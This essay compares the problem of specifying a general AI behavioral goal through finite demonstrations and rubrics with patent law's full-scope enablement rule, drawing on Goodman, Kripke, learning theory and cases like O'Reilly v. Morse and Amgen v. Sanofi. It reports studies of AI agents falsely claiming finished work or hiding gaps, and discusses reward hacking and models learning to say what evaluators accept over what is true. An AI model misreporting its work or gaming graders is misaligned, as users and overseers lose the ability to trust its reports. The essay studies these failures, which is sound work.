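# When Finite Examples Adequately Specify a General Behavioral Goal for AI

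## Goals, examples and patent claims

A behavioral goal for an AI system is a general description of how the system should act across a range of situations. For example, an assistant should tell the user whenever it has not done what the user asked. This one-sentence goal covers every request, whether for a review of forty source files, a travel booking, or a letter with an awkward word limit. Developers convey goals like this largely through finite sets of examples and grading criteria, and they want the behavior to hold on requests that nobody wrote down. Patent lawyers have argued since the 1850s over the same kind of question: whether an inventor who describes a few working devices may claim everything that does the same job.

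Current assistants often miss this goal. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave file-review tasks to twelve models working as agents, which opened files and ran commands on their own. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates do not apply to all work, but the problem also occurs in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work,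 includes a complaint from a user who discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, contrary to its report.

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents for such reports, defines the failure using two yes-or-no judgments. The failure occurs when the final report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the request, but the record of the work does not support that. An agent that fails and admits it counts as faithful. The definition is clear, but it treats completing fourteen files out of fifteen the same as completing none. It also doesn't cover whether the report tells the user which file is missing, which a developer may want.

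### How demonstrations and rubrics enter training

A demonstration pairs one input with the behavior the developer wants on it. For the goal above, the input might be a request to update fifteen files, together with a record showing that the assistant updated only fourteen. The developer wants a reply that names the remaining file and explains what went wrong. The developer would write many such pairs across different kinds of task, including some where the assistant finished everything and the reply just confirms it. Without those cases, an assistant that always apologized for unfinished work would also fit the demonstrations.

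OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the method as giving the model example prompts with correct responses, often written by people. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Training gets it to imitate the examples by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine those probabilities) to make the demonstrated replies more likely. If the demonstrations are pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), training raises the sum of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to reply yᵢ on input xᵢ. The sum includes no inputs outside the set, so the model's behavior on other inputs depends on how the weight changes generalize. Developers can also put a few demonstrations into the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, in which case the model has to infer the pattern from the prompt.

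A rubric is a list of criteria by which a grader, often another model, scores a behavior. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a reply y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y),

where s is the score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. For the fifteen files, a developer might write these three:

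- The reply names every file that the assistant did not update (weight 3).
- The reply claims no action that is missing from the record (weight 3).
- The assistant updated all fifteen files (weight 4).

Suppose the grader marks each criterion 0 or 1. An assistant that updates everything and reports it accurately scores 10. One that updates fourteen files and admits the gap scores 6, and one that updates fourteen but claims fifteen scores 0. These scores assume the grader can see the record. A grader that saw only the reply would probably give the false claim 10 as well, which would allow reward hacking, where a model raises its score while doing worse at what the score was meant to measure.

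Reinforcement learning uses rubric scores to train a model. The model writes replies, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. The usual version, as Shan and Shao describe it, also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the method with checklists in medicine and science. The dataset can be quite small. One run in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading, used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-written yes-or-no criteria each, and set aside a fifth of the prompts for validation. The mean training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell.

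A demonstration gives one good reply to a prompt but doesn't show which other replies would also have been good, while a rubric can score any reply to its prompt but doesn't provide one. Some rubrics apply to a single prompt. Others consist of general principles for all prompts, which Shan and Shao call a constitution. These principles state the goal in general terms, but during training the grader applies them only to the model's replies to the prompts in the set.

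### What a patent claims and what it discloses

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. The US patent office (USPTO) explains that a patent does not give the inventor a right to make the invention. For most inventions, the right lasts up to 20 years from the application. In exchange, the inventor has to publish how the invention works.

A patent's disclosure describes the invention, usually with examples. Its claims are numbered sentences at the end that set the limits of what the owner may exclude others from making or using. Lawyers call the disclosure the "specification", which can be confused with the specification of goals for AI. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, distinguished the two parts in *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010): "Claims define and circumscribe, the written description discloses and teaches."

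A patent claim can cover one thing or a class of things. Lawyers call the class a genus and each member a species. The inventors in *Ariad* had found how a protein called NF-κB switches on genes in the body's response to infection, and they claimed methods of reducing its activity in cells. Their claims covered the use of every substance that does this, whatever its chemistry. These were functional claims because they defined the genus by what its members do rather than what they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) describes another functional claim, which covered a class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies. The patents had specified 26 of them individually. A behavioral goal is functional in much the same way. For example, "Tell the user what you have not done" specifies a result but leaves the wording, timing and level of detail to the assistant.

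Examiners and courts judge a disclosure by how a person of ordinary skill in the field would read it. *Level of Ordinary Skill in the Art*, a section of the patent office's manual for examiners, describes this reader as a hypothetical person with presumed knowledge. A patent therefore need not teach what is already well known and, according to the USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, preferably omits it.

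Section 112(a) of the US patent statute, 35 U.S.C. §112, imposes three duties on the disclosure. It must set out the best way of carrying out the invention that the inventor has in mind. The other two duties, enablement and written description, limit how much the inventor may claim. Enablement requires that the disclosure teach the skilled person to make and use everything claimed without undue experimentation. Some trial and error is acceptable, and how much depends on the field. Written description requires that the disclosure show that the inventor had actually invented what the claim covers. After years of dispute, the court in *Ariad* settled that these are separate duties. Its opinion discusses an older case, *In re Ruschig* (1967), that illustrates the difference. The applicants had disclosed a family of about half a million possible compounds and later claimed one of them, chlorpropamide.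 A chemist might well have been able to make it, but the court in that case rejected the claim because nothing in the disclosure pointed to that compound as something the applicants had invented.

### A few cases and a whole class

In both fields somebody supplies a few cases, wants a whole class, and depends on a reader to get from one to the other.

| | Patent | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | Claim | Behavioral goal |
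| Class it covers | Genus | Input space: all the situations and requests in which the goal should hold |
| Cases supplied | Examples in the disclosure | Demonstrations, and prompts with rubrics |
| Reader | Skilled person | Learner: the AI system that trains on the examples or sees them in its prompt |
| Success | The reader can make and use everything claimed without undue experimentation | The learner acts as intended across the input space, within a stated error rate |

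Patent examples and training examples differ in an important way. A skilled person reads the claim along with the examples, so they know what result the inventor wants but may not know how to achieve it. A model in imitation training often has the opposite problem. It can already write "I did not open the last file", but it has to learn from the examples when to write it. Stating the goal alongside the examples narrows this gap, though the model still has to work out what counts as "done". The skilled person is also a legal fiction, so lawyers have to argue about what such a person could do, whereas a developer can test the model.

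That last point suggests defining adequacy by results. Let E be a set of examples, L a learner, and X an input space weighted by how often each input comes up. E adequately specifies a goal for L over X, within error rate ε, if, after training on E or seeing it in the prompt, L departs from the goal with probability at most ε on an input drawn from X. The claim that E is enough has no definite truth value unless L, X and ε are all specified.

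The figures from Smyth and colleagues show how much the choice of input space can change the measured error rate. Of the 1,140 runs, 622 ended in a misleading response about an incomplete review. The same behavior therefore gives an error rate of about 55% over all runs and 80.4% over the incomplete ones. On easy tasks that agents nearly always finish, the rate might be 2%, and a developer who tested only those tasks could conclude that the examples were adequate. For a goal about admitting failure, the sensible input space is the one where failures happen. Among incomplete runs, the misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, but these models differ in training as well as design, so the comparison cannot show what either would have learned from the same examples.

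### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When an assistant misses a goal, people tend to ask whether the examples were good enough, which combines three separate questions: whether the examples identify the goal, whether the assistant can achieve it, and whether anyone can check that it did.

Suppose that in every training case the assistant finished the work and truthfully reported it finished. Those cases fit the goals "report what you did" and "report that the work is finished" equally well. Smyth and colleagues raise this as one possible explanation of their results, though they did not test it. If finishing took little effort throughout training, the training signal did not distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would show only later, on tasks where finishing takes a lot of effort. Whatever caused their results, even a very skilled learner could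 not tell from these cases alone which of the two goals the developer meant.

A model can also fail to follow a very clear instruction because it lacks the ability. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, and it labeled its sentences with the wrong word counts. OpenAI had also trained it to write a second report on whether it had followed its instructions, with a separate reward based only on that report's honesty. In that report, the model admitted that it had missed the counts. Across tests built to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. Nearly all of these failures to admit occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.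 More demonstrations of candor would not obviously help in such cases, because a model cannot report an error that it has not detected. Inability is a less likely explanation for the file reviews, because the files fit within every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and the agent disclosed the gap in 19.6% of the incomplete runs.

Whether a claim can be checked depends on what evidence survives and who sees it. Smyth and colleagues could compare each final response with a full transcript of the agent's actions, but a user who reads only the response does not make that comparison. Even a diligent reader may need more than a list of changes. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The agent had added the code, but the code discarded every command it received because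 each began with a comment. The user discovered the problem after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had conceded or corrected after users challenged them. For 56 of these claims, the records still did not establish the state of the work described.

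## Why examples alone cannot fix a general goal

Adding a few examples of unfinished work to the training data would separate "report what you did" from "report that the work is finished", so it can look as if a developer who left them out was just careless. But other pairs of goals would still fit the larger set, and the same is true of any finite set of examples. The argument for this has three premises:

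1. The input space contains inputs that are not among the examples.
2. For any finite set of examples, at least two goals agree on every example and disagree on some other input.
3. A learner with nothing but the examples to go on has no reason to prefer one of those goals to the other.

If a learner does arrive at the intended goal, then, something besides the examples must have helped it get there.

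Nearly every behavioral goal applies to inputs that its examples don't cover. If a developer could list every request in advance, the model wouldn't need to generalize. The premises about rival goals need more defense, and philosophers worked on them decades before language models existed.

### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known case in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose every emerald examined before some time t was green. This seems to support the prediction that the next emerald will be green. Goodman then defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The observations fit the rule "all emeralds are green", but they equally fit the rule "all emeralds are grue", which implies that the first emerald examined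 after t will be blue. Neither rule requires an emerald to change color, because the rules differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before t.

Preferring the simpler rule does not settle the choice between "green" and "grue", because which rule looks simpler depends on the words one starts with. "Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition contains a date. But suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before t and otherwise green. Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", which also contains a date. He favored "green" because people have used it in many past predictions and have not used "grue" in any. That may well be a good reason, but it is a fact about the people who make the predictions, and nobody could discover it by examining emeralds.

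Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a person who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has ever done fits quus, and according to quus the answer should have been 5. The choice of 57 is not important because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out, there will always be some number larger than any that a person has dealt with. The person might reply that they are applying the same rule as before, but they had only ever given themselves a finite number of examples of it, so Kripke asks "who is to say what function this was?" (quoted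 in Sider, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*).

A learner has to work out from examples what the developer meant, and plus and quus fit the same examples. This problem remains even if the developer meant something definite, so a developer can set aside the worry of Kripke's skeptic, who asks what fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus and suspects there is none.

### Counting the rules

Goodman and Kripke each described one rival rule, but in a small artificial case we can count every possible rule. Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to add a warning to its reply, and ten yes-or-no features describe each situation, such as whether a file went unread, whether a test failed, and whether the user asked for a short answer. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. A rule assigns "warn" or "don't warn" to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

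Now suppose the developer labels 26 situations, the same as the number of antibodies that the patents in *Amgen* specified individually. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so 26 labels leave only about one rule in 67 million. That is still 2⁹⁹⁸ rules, and in any unlabeled situation exactly half of them require a warning. This is because reversing any remaining rule's answer for that one situation produces another rule that fits all 26 labels, so the remaining rules come in pairs that give opposite answers there. Even after 1,023 labels, two rules are left, and they give opposite answers for the last situation.

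*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a general formula for the number of rules that fit a set of labeled examples. If there are n inputs, k possible answers and m labeled inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the labels. On each unlabeled input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those rules give each possible answer.

This count illustrates the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs outside the examples. If every possible rule gets equal weight, all learning methods have the same average off-training-set error, which is 50% in the warning case. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, under the same equal weighting, this has no overall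 advantage in off-training-set error over keeping the worst.

The weak point is the equal weighting, which treats the right answer in each situation as a separate coin flip, so that knowing 1,023 of the answers would give no information about the last. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that nothing justifies this assumption and that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible. They do accept the narrower lesson that any method that learns only from data must have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit the same data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses the same dependence as a formula, in which a method's accuracy on new inputs depends on how well it is aligned with the rules that are actually likely to hold in the world.

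The right bias can make an enormous difference. Suppose the learner considers only rules that depend on a single feature, such as "warn if a file went unread" or "warn unless the user asked for a short answer". There are just 20 of these, and five well-chosen situations are enough to tell them all apart. If the developer's rule is among the 20, five examples settle what to do in all 1,024 situations. If it isn't, this learner will never find it, however many examples it gets. (Bounds on sample size in learning theory generalize this calculation.)

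Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a single bias, a preference for rules that a short computer program can express, would work in every interesting domain. This is plausible for the warning case, because most of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules have no description much shorter than the full list of 1,024 answers, and no developer would want to teach them. But the learner must already have this preference, since the 26 labels fit long rules just as well as short ones.

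### What a demonstrator wants

Developers usually hope that a model will learn a demonstrator's goal as well as their actions. In reinforcement learning, a goal is typically a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes. The optimal behavior is whatever earns the most reward on average. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations and looks for the reward function that would explain them. Ng and Russell, who published early algorithms for this in 2000, recognized that many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. For example, a reward function that gives zero for every step makes all behavior equally optimal.

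More data of the same kind would not remove all of this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) assumes unlimited data and works out exactly which reward functions would still fit. The ambiguity is harmless when all the reward functions that fit lead to the same behavior in the setting where the developer plans to use them, as is often the case. For example, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change what the agent should do.

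The ambiguity can matter a great deal when the setting changes. Suppose an agent can either send a request to a server or do nothing, and half of all requests succeed in training. One reward function gives 1 point for sending a request, whether or not it succeeds. Another gives 3 points if the request succeeds and −1 if it fails. Both give 0 for doing nothing. Sending a request earns 1 point on average under either function, so both explain why a demonstrator would always send one. If the agent then moves to a server where every request fails, the first function still favors sending requests, while the second favors doing nothing. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad class of data sources, including demonstrations of optimal behavior, the learned rewards can take essentially any values for actions whose consequences differ between training and use. Their proof relies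 on rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action, as they do in this example.

In that example the demonstrator always chose the best action, but real people forget things and make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner could infer without knowing how rational the demonstrator is. They modeled a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns the reward into behavior, so the observed behavior is π = p(R). They showed that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. One such planner simply produces π whatever the reward is. So even knowing what a person would do in every situation does not rule out any hypothesis about what the person wants.

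A demonstrator who always admits to unfinished work might want the user to know the truth and be good at acting on that wish. They might also want nothing and behave this way out of habit. Or they might want to deceive the user but be so incompetent that they always choose the worst option by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann write the incompetent version of a planner p as −p, where −p(R) = p(−R) for a reward R. Reversing both the planner and the reward then gives −p(−R) = p(R), which is the behavior the learner started with.

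Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out even the implausible one that the demonstrator is a hopeless liar. Describing the demonstrator as a creature of habit takes barely more space than describing the behavior itself. The realistic explanation is longer because it has to include what the person values and the particular ways in which they go wrong. Its exact opposite is about the same length, since it only adds two minus signs. This part of their argument is semi-formal. The length of a description depends on the programming language, much as the simplicity of "green" depended on the vocabulary, and which languages count as reasonable is an open problem. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they make mistakes, which it cannot get from observation alone.

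A learner that just copies its demonstrator can avoid this problem until the developer wants the model to do better than the demonstrator, or to act in situations the demonstrator never faced. If the demonstrator fails to mention an unread file in one demonstration out of fifty, the learner has to treat the omission either as a mistake or as part of the goal.

With enough of the right assumptions, the ambiguity disappears completely. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give an example about writing stories for a child called Alice. The learner knows that children care about exactly four features of a story, and that Alice's score for a story is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes that feature. She scores four stories:

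| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If n is Alice's liking for non-linear storytelling and m is her liking for moral lessons, stories 2 and 4 give n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4. The only solution is n = 2 and m = −1. Story 3 then gives 1 for scariness, and story 1 gives −2 for rule-breaking. These four examples are enough for the learner to predict Alice's score for any story.

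Lang and Forré show that this works whenever the features of every possible story are weighted sums of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the examples. But the learner was given the complete list of features, how strongly each one appeared to Alice, and the fact that their effects add up. If Alice also cared about talking animals and none of the four stories had any, her scores would be the same whether she loved talking animals or hated them.

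### Accurate reports and acceptable reports

In most of the cases so far, we can easily name a further observation that would separate the rivals. Someone could examine an emerald after t, label one more situation, or show what the demonstrator does when the server always fails. The case is harder when the rival goal concerns the person who provides the examples.

Training examples cannot favor the goal "report accurately" over the goal "report what the labeler would accept as accurate", where the labeler is whoever decides which reports in the training data are right. Every report the labeler marks as accurate is, by definition, one the labeler would accept, so every example fits the approval goal. An example also fits the accuracy goal if the labeler was right, but it fits only the approval goal if the labeler was wrong. Ten thousand more examples judged the same way by the same labeler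 would therefore leave the two goals tied at best.

The goals of accuracy and acceptance lead to different behavior when the labeler misses something. In the database case from Yang and colleagues, a labeler who checked only that the agent had added the code would have accepted its false report. A model that noticed the code didn't work would have corrected the report if it aimed at accuracy, but would have had no reason to if it aimed at acceptance.

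This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the problem in 2021. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains, they contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

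Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The goal they study is honesty, which they define as reporting one's own best guess, because a model cannot report facts it has no way of knowing. In their example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say. It would then give the engineer's wrong answer on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

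Two theorems describe when training can produce a model that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every model that gets the highest possible training reward will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the second theorem shows only that a simulator is possible. It applies to training methods that don't favor any one of several equally capable models. Real training methods probably do, because they have inductive biases, and the theorem doesn't establish whether those biases favor simulators.

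One kind of evidence that could separate accuracy from approval is a set of cases in which the labeler would be wrong and somebody else knows the truth. A developer can create such cases by planting a fault in some code and rewarding only the reports that mention it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provides 12 datasets, each with one set of true labels and one set containing plausible, systematic errors. Training on the true labels where the two sets disagree would count against the goal "say what the mistaken labeler would accept", but not against "say what the person who planted the faults would accept", so the same problem remains with a better-informed labeler. The training may still be very useful in practice if that labeler is rarely wrong.

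A developer can also use knowledge of the labeler. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them, so the scores are consistent with a goal that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding one block whose vulnerability the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity. This works only if the learner correctly models what the evaluator believed about each block, including the misjudged one.

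*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and giving it information about the level each time. Developers would then ask the deployed model to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. The range of levels shows the model how acceptable answers change as evaluators improve, which examples from one labeler cannot do. But none of the labels come from an ideal evaluator, so the model still has to extrapolate from the evaluators it has seen.

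Developers could also base feedback on a model's internal workings. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues covers feedback that depends only on what a model does, and they suggest using interpretability methods, which study those internal workings. There is some reason to think this could work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites a 2022 study by Burns and colleagues that found, without using any labels for truth, patterns in models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. A developer who relied on such a pattern would still need to test it where people are wrong, to check that it tracks the truth and not just what people generally believe.

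### How people learn from a few examples

This argument may seem to prove too much. If finite examples could never convey a general rule, schools could not teach arithmetic, yet children learn to add from a limited number of sums and don't grow up using quus.

But children have more than the sums to go on. They have counted objects, heard explanations, and share their teachers' sense of what it means to carry on in the same way. The rule that comes naturally to a child is therefore usually the one the teacher meant. We would expect teaching to succeed when the learner's inductive bias matches the teacher's intentions in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point about inferring what other people want. Behavior alone cannot show whether someone is acting irrationally, yet people often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and how they fail.

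A language model trained on vast amounts of human writing probably shares many of these tendencies, so it would be surprising if it learned a grue-like rule that changed on an arbitrary date. Approval is a more plausible alternative to the intended goal because people ordinarily seek it. People often write what they expect a reader to accept, and a model that predicts their writing well needs some grasp of what readers will believe. Human-like tendencies could therefore lead a model to either goal, and the fact that people rarely learn quus gives little reason to expect the intended one.

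For any set of examples that leaves out part of the input space, one can describe a learner that fits every example but behaves wrongly on all other inputs, and another that needs no examples because it already behaves as the developer wants. Whether a set of examples is adequate therefore depends on the tendencies the learner has before it sees them. The argument establishes only this dependence, not how often an actual model trained on a reasonable set of examples will learn the wrong goal.

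## The patent rule that a claim must be enabled across its full scope

The skilled person in patent law also brings knowledge to the examples, and an inventor may rely on that knowledge when claiming more than the examples show. But the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023) that a patent claiming a whole class of things must enable a skilled person to make and use the whole class, so an inventor who claims more has to teach more. Lawyers call this full-scope enablement. The public grants a patent in exchange for that teaching, so it loses out if the inventor teaches too little for what the patent claims.

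The rule does not require an inventor to describe every member of a class individually. Lawyers have argued for about 170 years over what description is enough instead, and the Supreme Court has mostly answered by comparing new patents with older ones, starting with the telegraph patent.

### Morse's eighth claim

Samuel Morse thought of an electric telegraph in 1832, on a ship from France to New York, and had sketched an instrument before he landed. The hardest problem was that an electric current weakens as it travels along a wire, and beyond a certain distance it was too weak to move anything. Morse solved this in about 1837 by combining several circuits, each with its own battery. He received a patent in 1840, which the patent office reissued in 1848. He sued Henry O'Reilly, who had built a telegraph line from Louisville to Nashville.

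Morse's telegraph patent had eight claims. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the first seven, which covered the machinery and systems Morse had described, and found that O'Reilly had infringed the patent. In the eighth claim, Morse declined to limit himself to that machinery and claimed the use of electric current, "however developed", to print intelligible characters at any distance. The Court struck down this claim as too broad.

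Chief Justice Roger Taney worried that a later inventor might find a simpler and cheaper way to print at a distance, using electricity but none of Morse's machinery, and still need Morse's permission to use it. Morse, meanwhile, could use new discoveries about electricity without describing them in a patent, so when his patent expired, the public would have to ask him how his latest telegraph worked. Taney also pointed out that if the eighth claim were valid, Morse need not have described any machinery at all. He could have written only that he had discovered how to print at a distance with electromagnetism, and nobody thought that would be enough for a patent.

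Morse's side relied on an English case that had upheld Neilson's patent on blowing heated air into iron furnaces. The patent covered any heated container between the blower and the furnace, and it gave only general directions for building one. Taney thought the cases were different because Neilson's method worked, to some degree, with a container of any shape and any means of heating it. Printing at a distance with an electric current requires complicated and delicate machinery of the right kind, and Morse had described only his own. Taney therefore objected to Morse's claim because it left open the machinery that made a telegraph work, not simply because it was broad.

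Some scholars think Taney got this wrong. Mossoff (2014), in *O'Reilly v. Morse*, calls the conventional view of the case "profoundly mistaken" because it ignores the circumstances in which Morse invented and commercialized the telegraph. This historical criticism may be fair, but the Supreme Court unanimously relied on the conventional view in *Amgen*, so it is still the law.

### A starch defined by its glue

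Seventy-four years after *Morse*, the Court considered a claim that left an ingredient open. Furniture makers used animal glue to stick thin sheets of wood together because it was fluid enough to spread with only three parts of water to one of glue. Ordinary starch glue was too thick with that little water, and with four parts or more it warped the wood and dried too weak. Glue makers already knew a chemical treatment that made starch absorb less water. The inventor, Perkins, contributed the point at which to stop the treatment, just before the starch turned into dextrin, which makes poor glue. The patent specified this point and described two tests for recognizing it.

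Perkins also claimed, in effect, every starch glue that had substantially the properties of animal glue when mixed with about three parts of water or less. The Holland Furniture Company then bought a natural starch that already absorbed little water and made a comparable glue from it without the chemical treatment.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broad claim in *Holland Furniture Co. v. Perkins Glue Co.* (1928). The claim identified the starch only by what the finished glue could do, so a glue maker could find out whether a starch qualified only by making glue from it. The patent's owner had itself argued that laboratory tests would not be enough and that the only satisfactory test was probably a large-scale factory trial. Other glue makers would therefore have needed "elaborate experimentation" to use the invention, or even to avoid infringing the patent. The Court did not object to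 a patent on glue made from the kind of starch Perkins had described.

### How much testing an inventor may leave to others

A patent can be valid even if people must do some testing to use the invention. James Wood patented a way of making bricks by mixing coal dust into the clay. His general rule was three quarters of a bushel of coal dust for every thousand bricks, but he noted that some clays might need an eighth more and others no more than half a bushel. A lower court threw out the patent because a brickmaker would have to experiment to find the right amount. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Wood v. Underhill* (1847). Chief Justice Taney held that the general rule was exact enough for the patent to be valid on its face, and that the variations were exceptions for unusual clays.

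The *Amgen* opinion says this decision upheld Wood's claim, but the Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the instructions were good enough. Taney added that Wood should not have a patent if clays varied so much that every brickmaker had to experiment first.

The U.S. Supreme Court was more tolerant in *Minerals Separation, Ltd. v. Hyde* (1916), a case about separating metal from crushed ore. The inventors had found that if they mixed the ore with water and a fraction of 1% of its weight in oil, then beat air into the mixture, a froth would carry most of the metal to the surface. Users had to run preliminary tests on each ore to find the best amount of oil and stirring. The Court accepted this because ores vary infinitely and no patent could list the best treatment for each one. But it rejected three claims that did not limit the oil to that small fraction.

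This decision is hard to reconcile with Taney's warning about clay, because every new ore needed testing. But in both cases the tests adjusted a recipe that already worked, and a miner who used slightly too much oil would probably still have recovered some metal. In *Holland Furniture*, testing was the only way to find out whether a starch would work at all, and one failure gave the glue maker little idea which starch to try next.

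### The 26 antibodies in Amgen v. Sanofi

High levels of LDL cholesterol can lead to heart attacks and strokes. Receptors in the body remove this cholesterol from the blood, and a natural protein called PCSK9 binds to those receptors and breaks them down. In the mid-2000s several drug companies began looking for antibodies (proteins that attach to a particular target) that would stop PCSK9 from doing this. The antibodies were meant to bind to the "sweet spot", a region made up of 15 of PCSK9's 692 amino acids.

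Amgen and Sanofi each developed such a drug, and in 2011 each company obtained a patent on its own antibody, which it identified by its sequence of amino acids. Those patents were not in dispute. In 2014 Amgen obtained two more and sued Sanofi for infringing them. The claims at issue covered every antibody that performs two functions:

- It binds to specific amino acids in the sweet spot of PCSK9.
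- It blocks PCSK9 from binding to LDL receptors.

An antibody can bind without blocking, because blocking requires a sufficiently broad, strong and stable bond. Amgen disclosed the sequences of 26 antibodies that do both and the three-dimensional structures of two of them. The trial court found that the claims covered at least millions of candidates.

Amgen also described two methods for making more of these antibodies. It called the first one the "roadmap":

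1. Generate a range of antibodies in the lab.
2. Test them to see whether any bind to PCSK9.
3. Test the ones that do, to see whether any bind to the sweet spot.
4. Test the ones that bind there, to see whether any block PCSK9 from binding to LDL receptors.

The second method, "conservative substitution", was to make small changes to an antibody that works:

1. Start with an antibody known to perform both functions.
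2. Replace selected amino acids with others known to have similar properties.
3. Test the new antibody to see whether it also performs both functions.

Scientists who followed these methods could expect to find more of the claimed antibodies. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough, and Justice Neil Gorsuch called the methods "little more than two research assignments". With either method, scientists would not know whether an antibody worked until they tested it. The roadmap was the trial-and-error process that Amgen itself had used. Conservative substitution also required testing, because changing even one amino acid can alter an antibody's structure and function in ways that scientists could not always predict. Amgen's own expert had testified at trial that translating a sequence into a known three-dimensional structure was still impossible.

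The Court had no doubt that Amgen had enabled the 26 antibodies, and even Sanofi agreed. It also left open the possibility that such methods might be enough for some other patent, perhaps one that identified a quality common to every antibody that works. (It took this exception from the *Incandescent Lamp* case of 1895, about an attempt to claim all fibrous and textile materials for light bulbs.)

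### The lock with 100 tumblers

The Court explained its decision with an analogy from a brief by a group of law professors. In the analogy, a combination lock has 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions (presumably because proteins contain 20 standard amino acids). By trial and error, an inventor finds 26 combinations that open the lock. The inventor then claims every combination that opens it, and tells others to try settings at random and record the ones that work.

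The lock has 20¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10¹³⁰. If one setting in a million opens it (the Court gave no figure), then about 10¹²⁴ settings work, and the inventor has disclosed 26 of them. Someone trying settings at random would need a million attempts on average to find another, and finding it would not make the next one easier to find.

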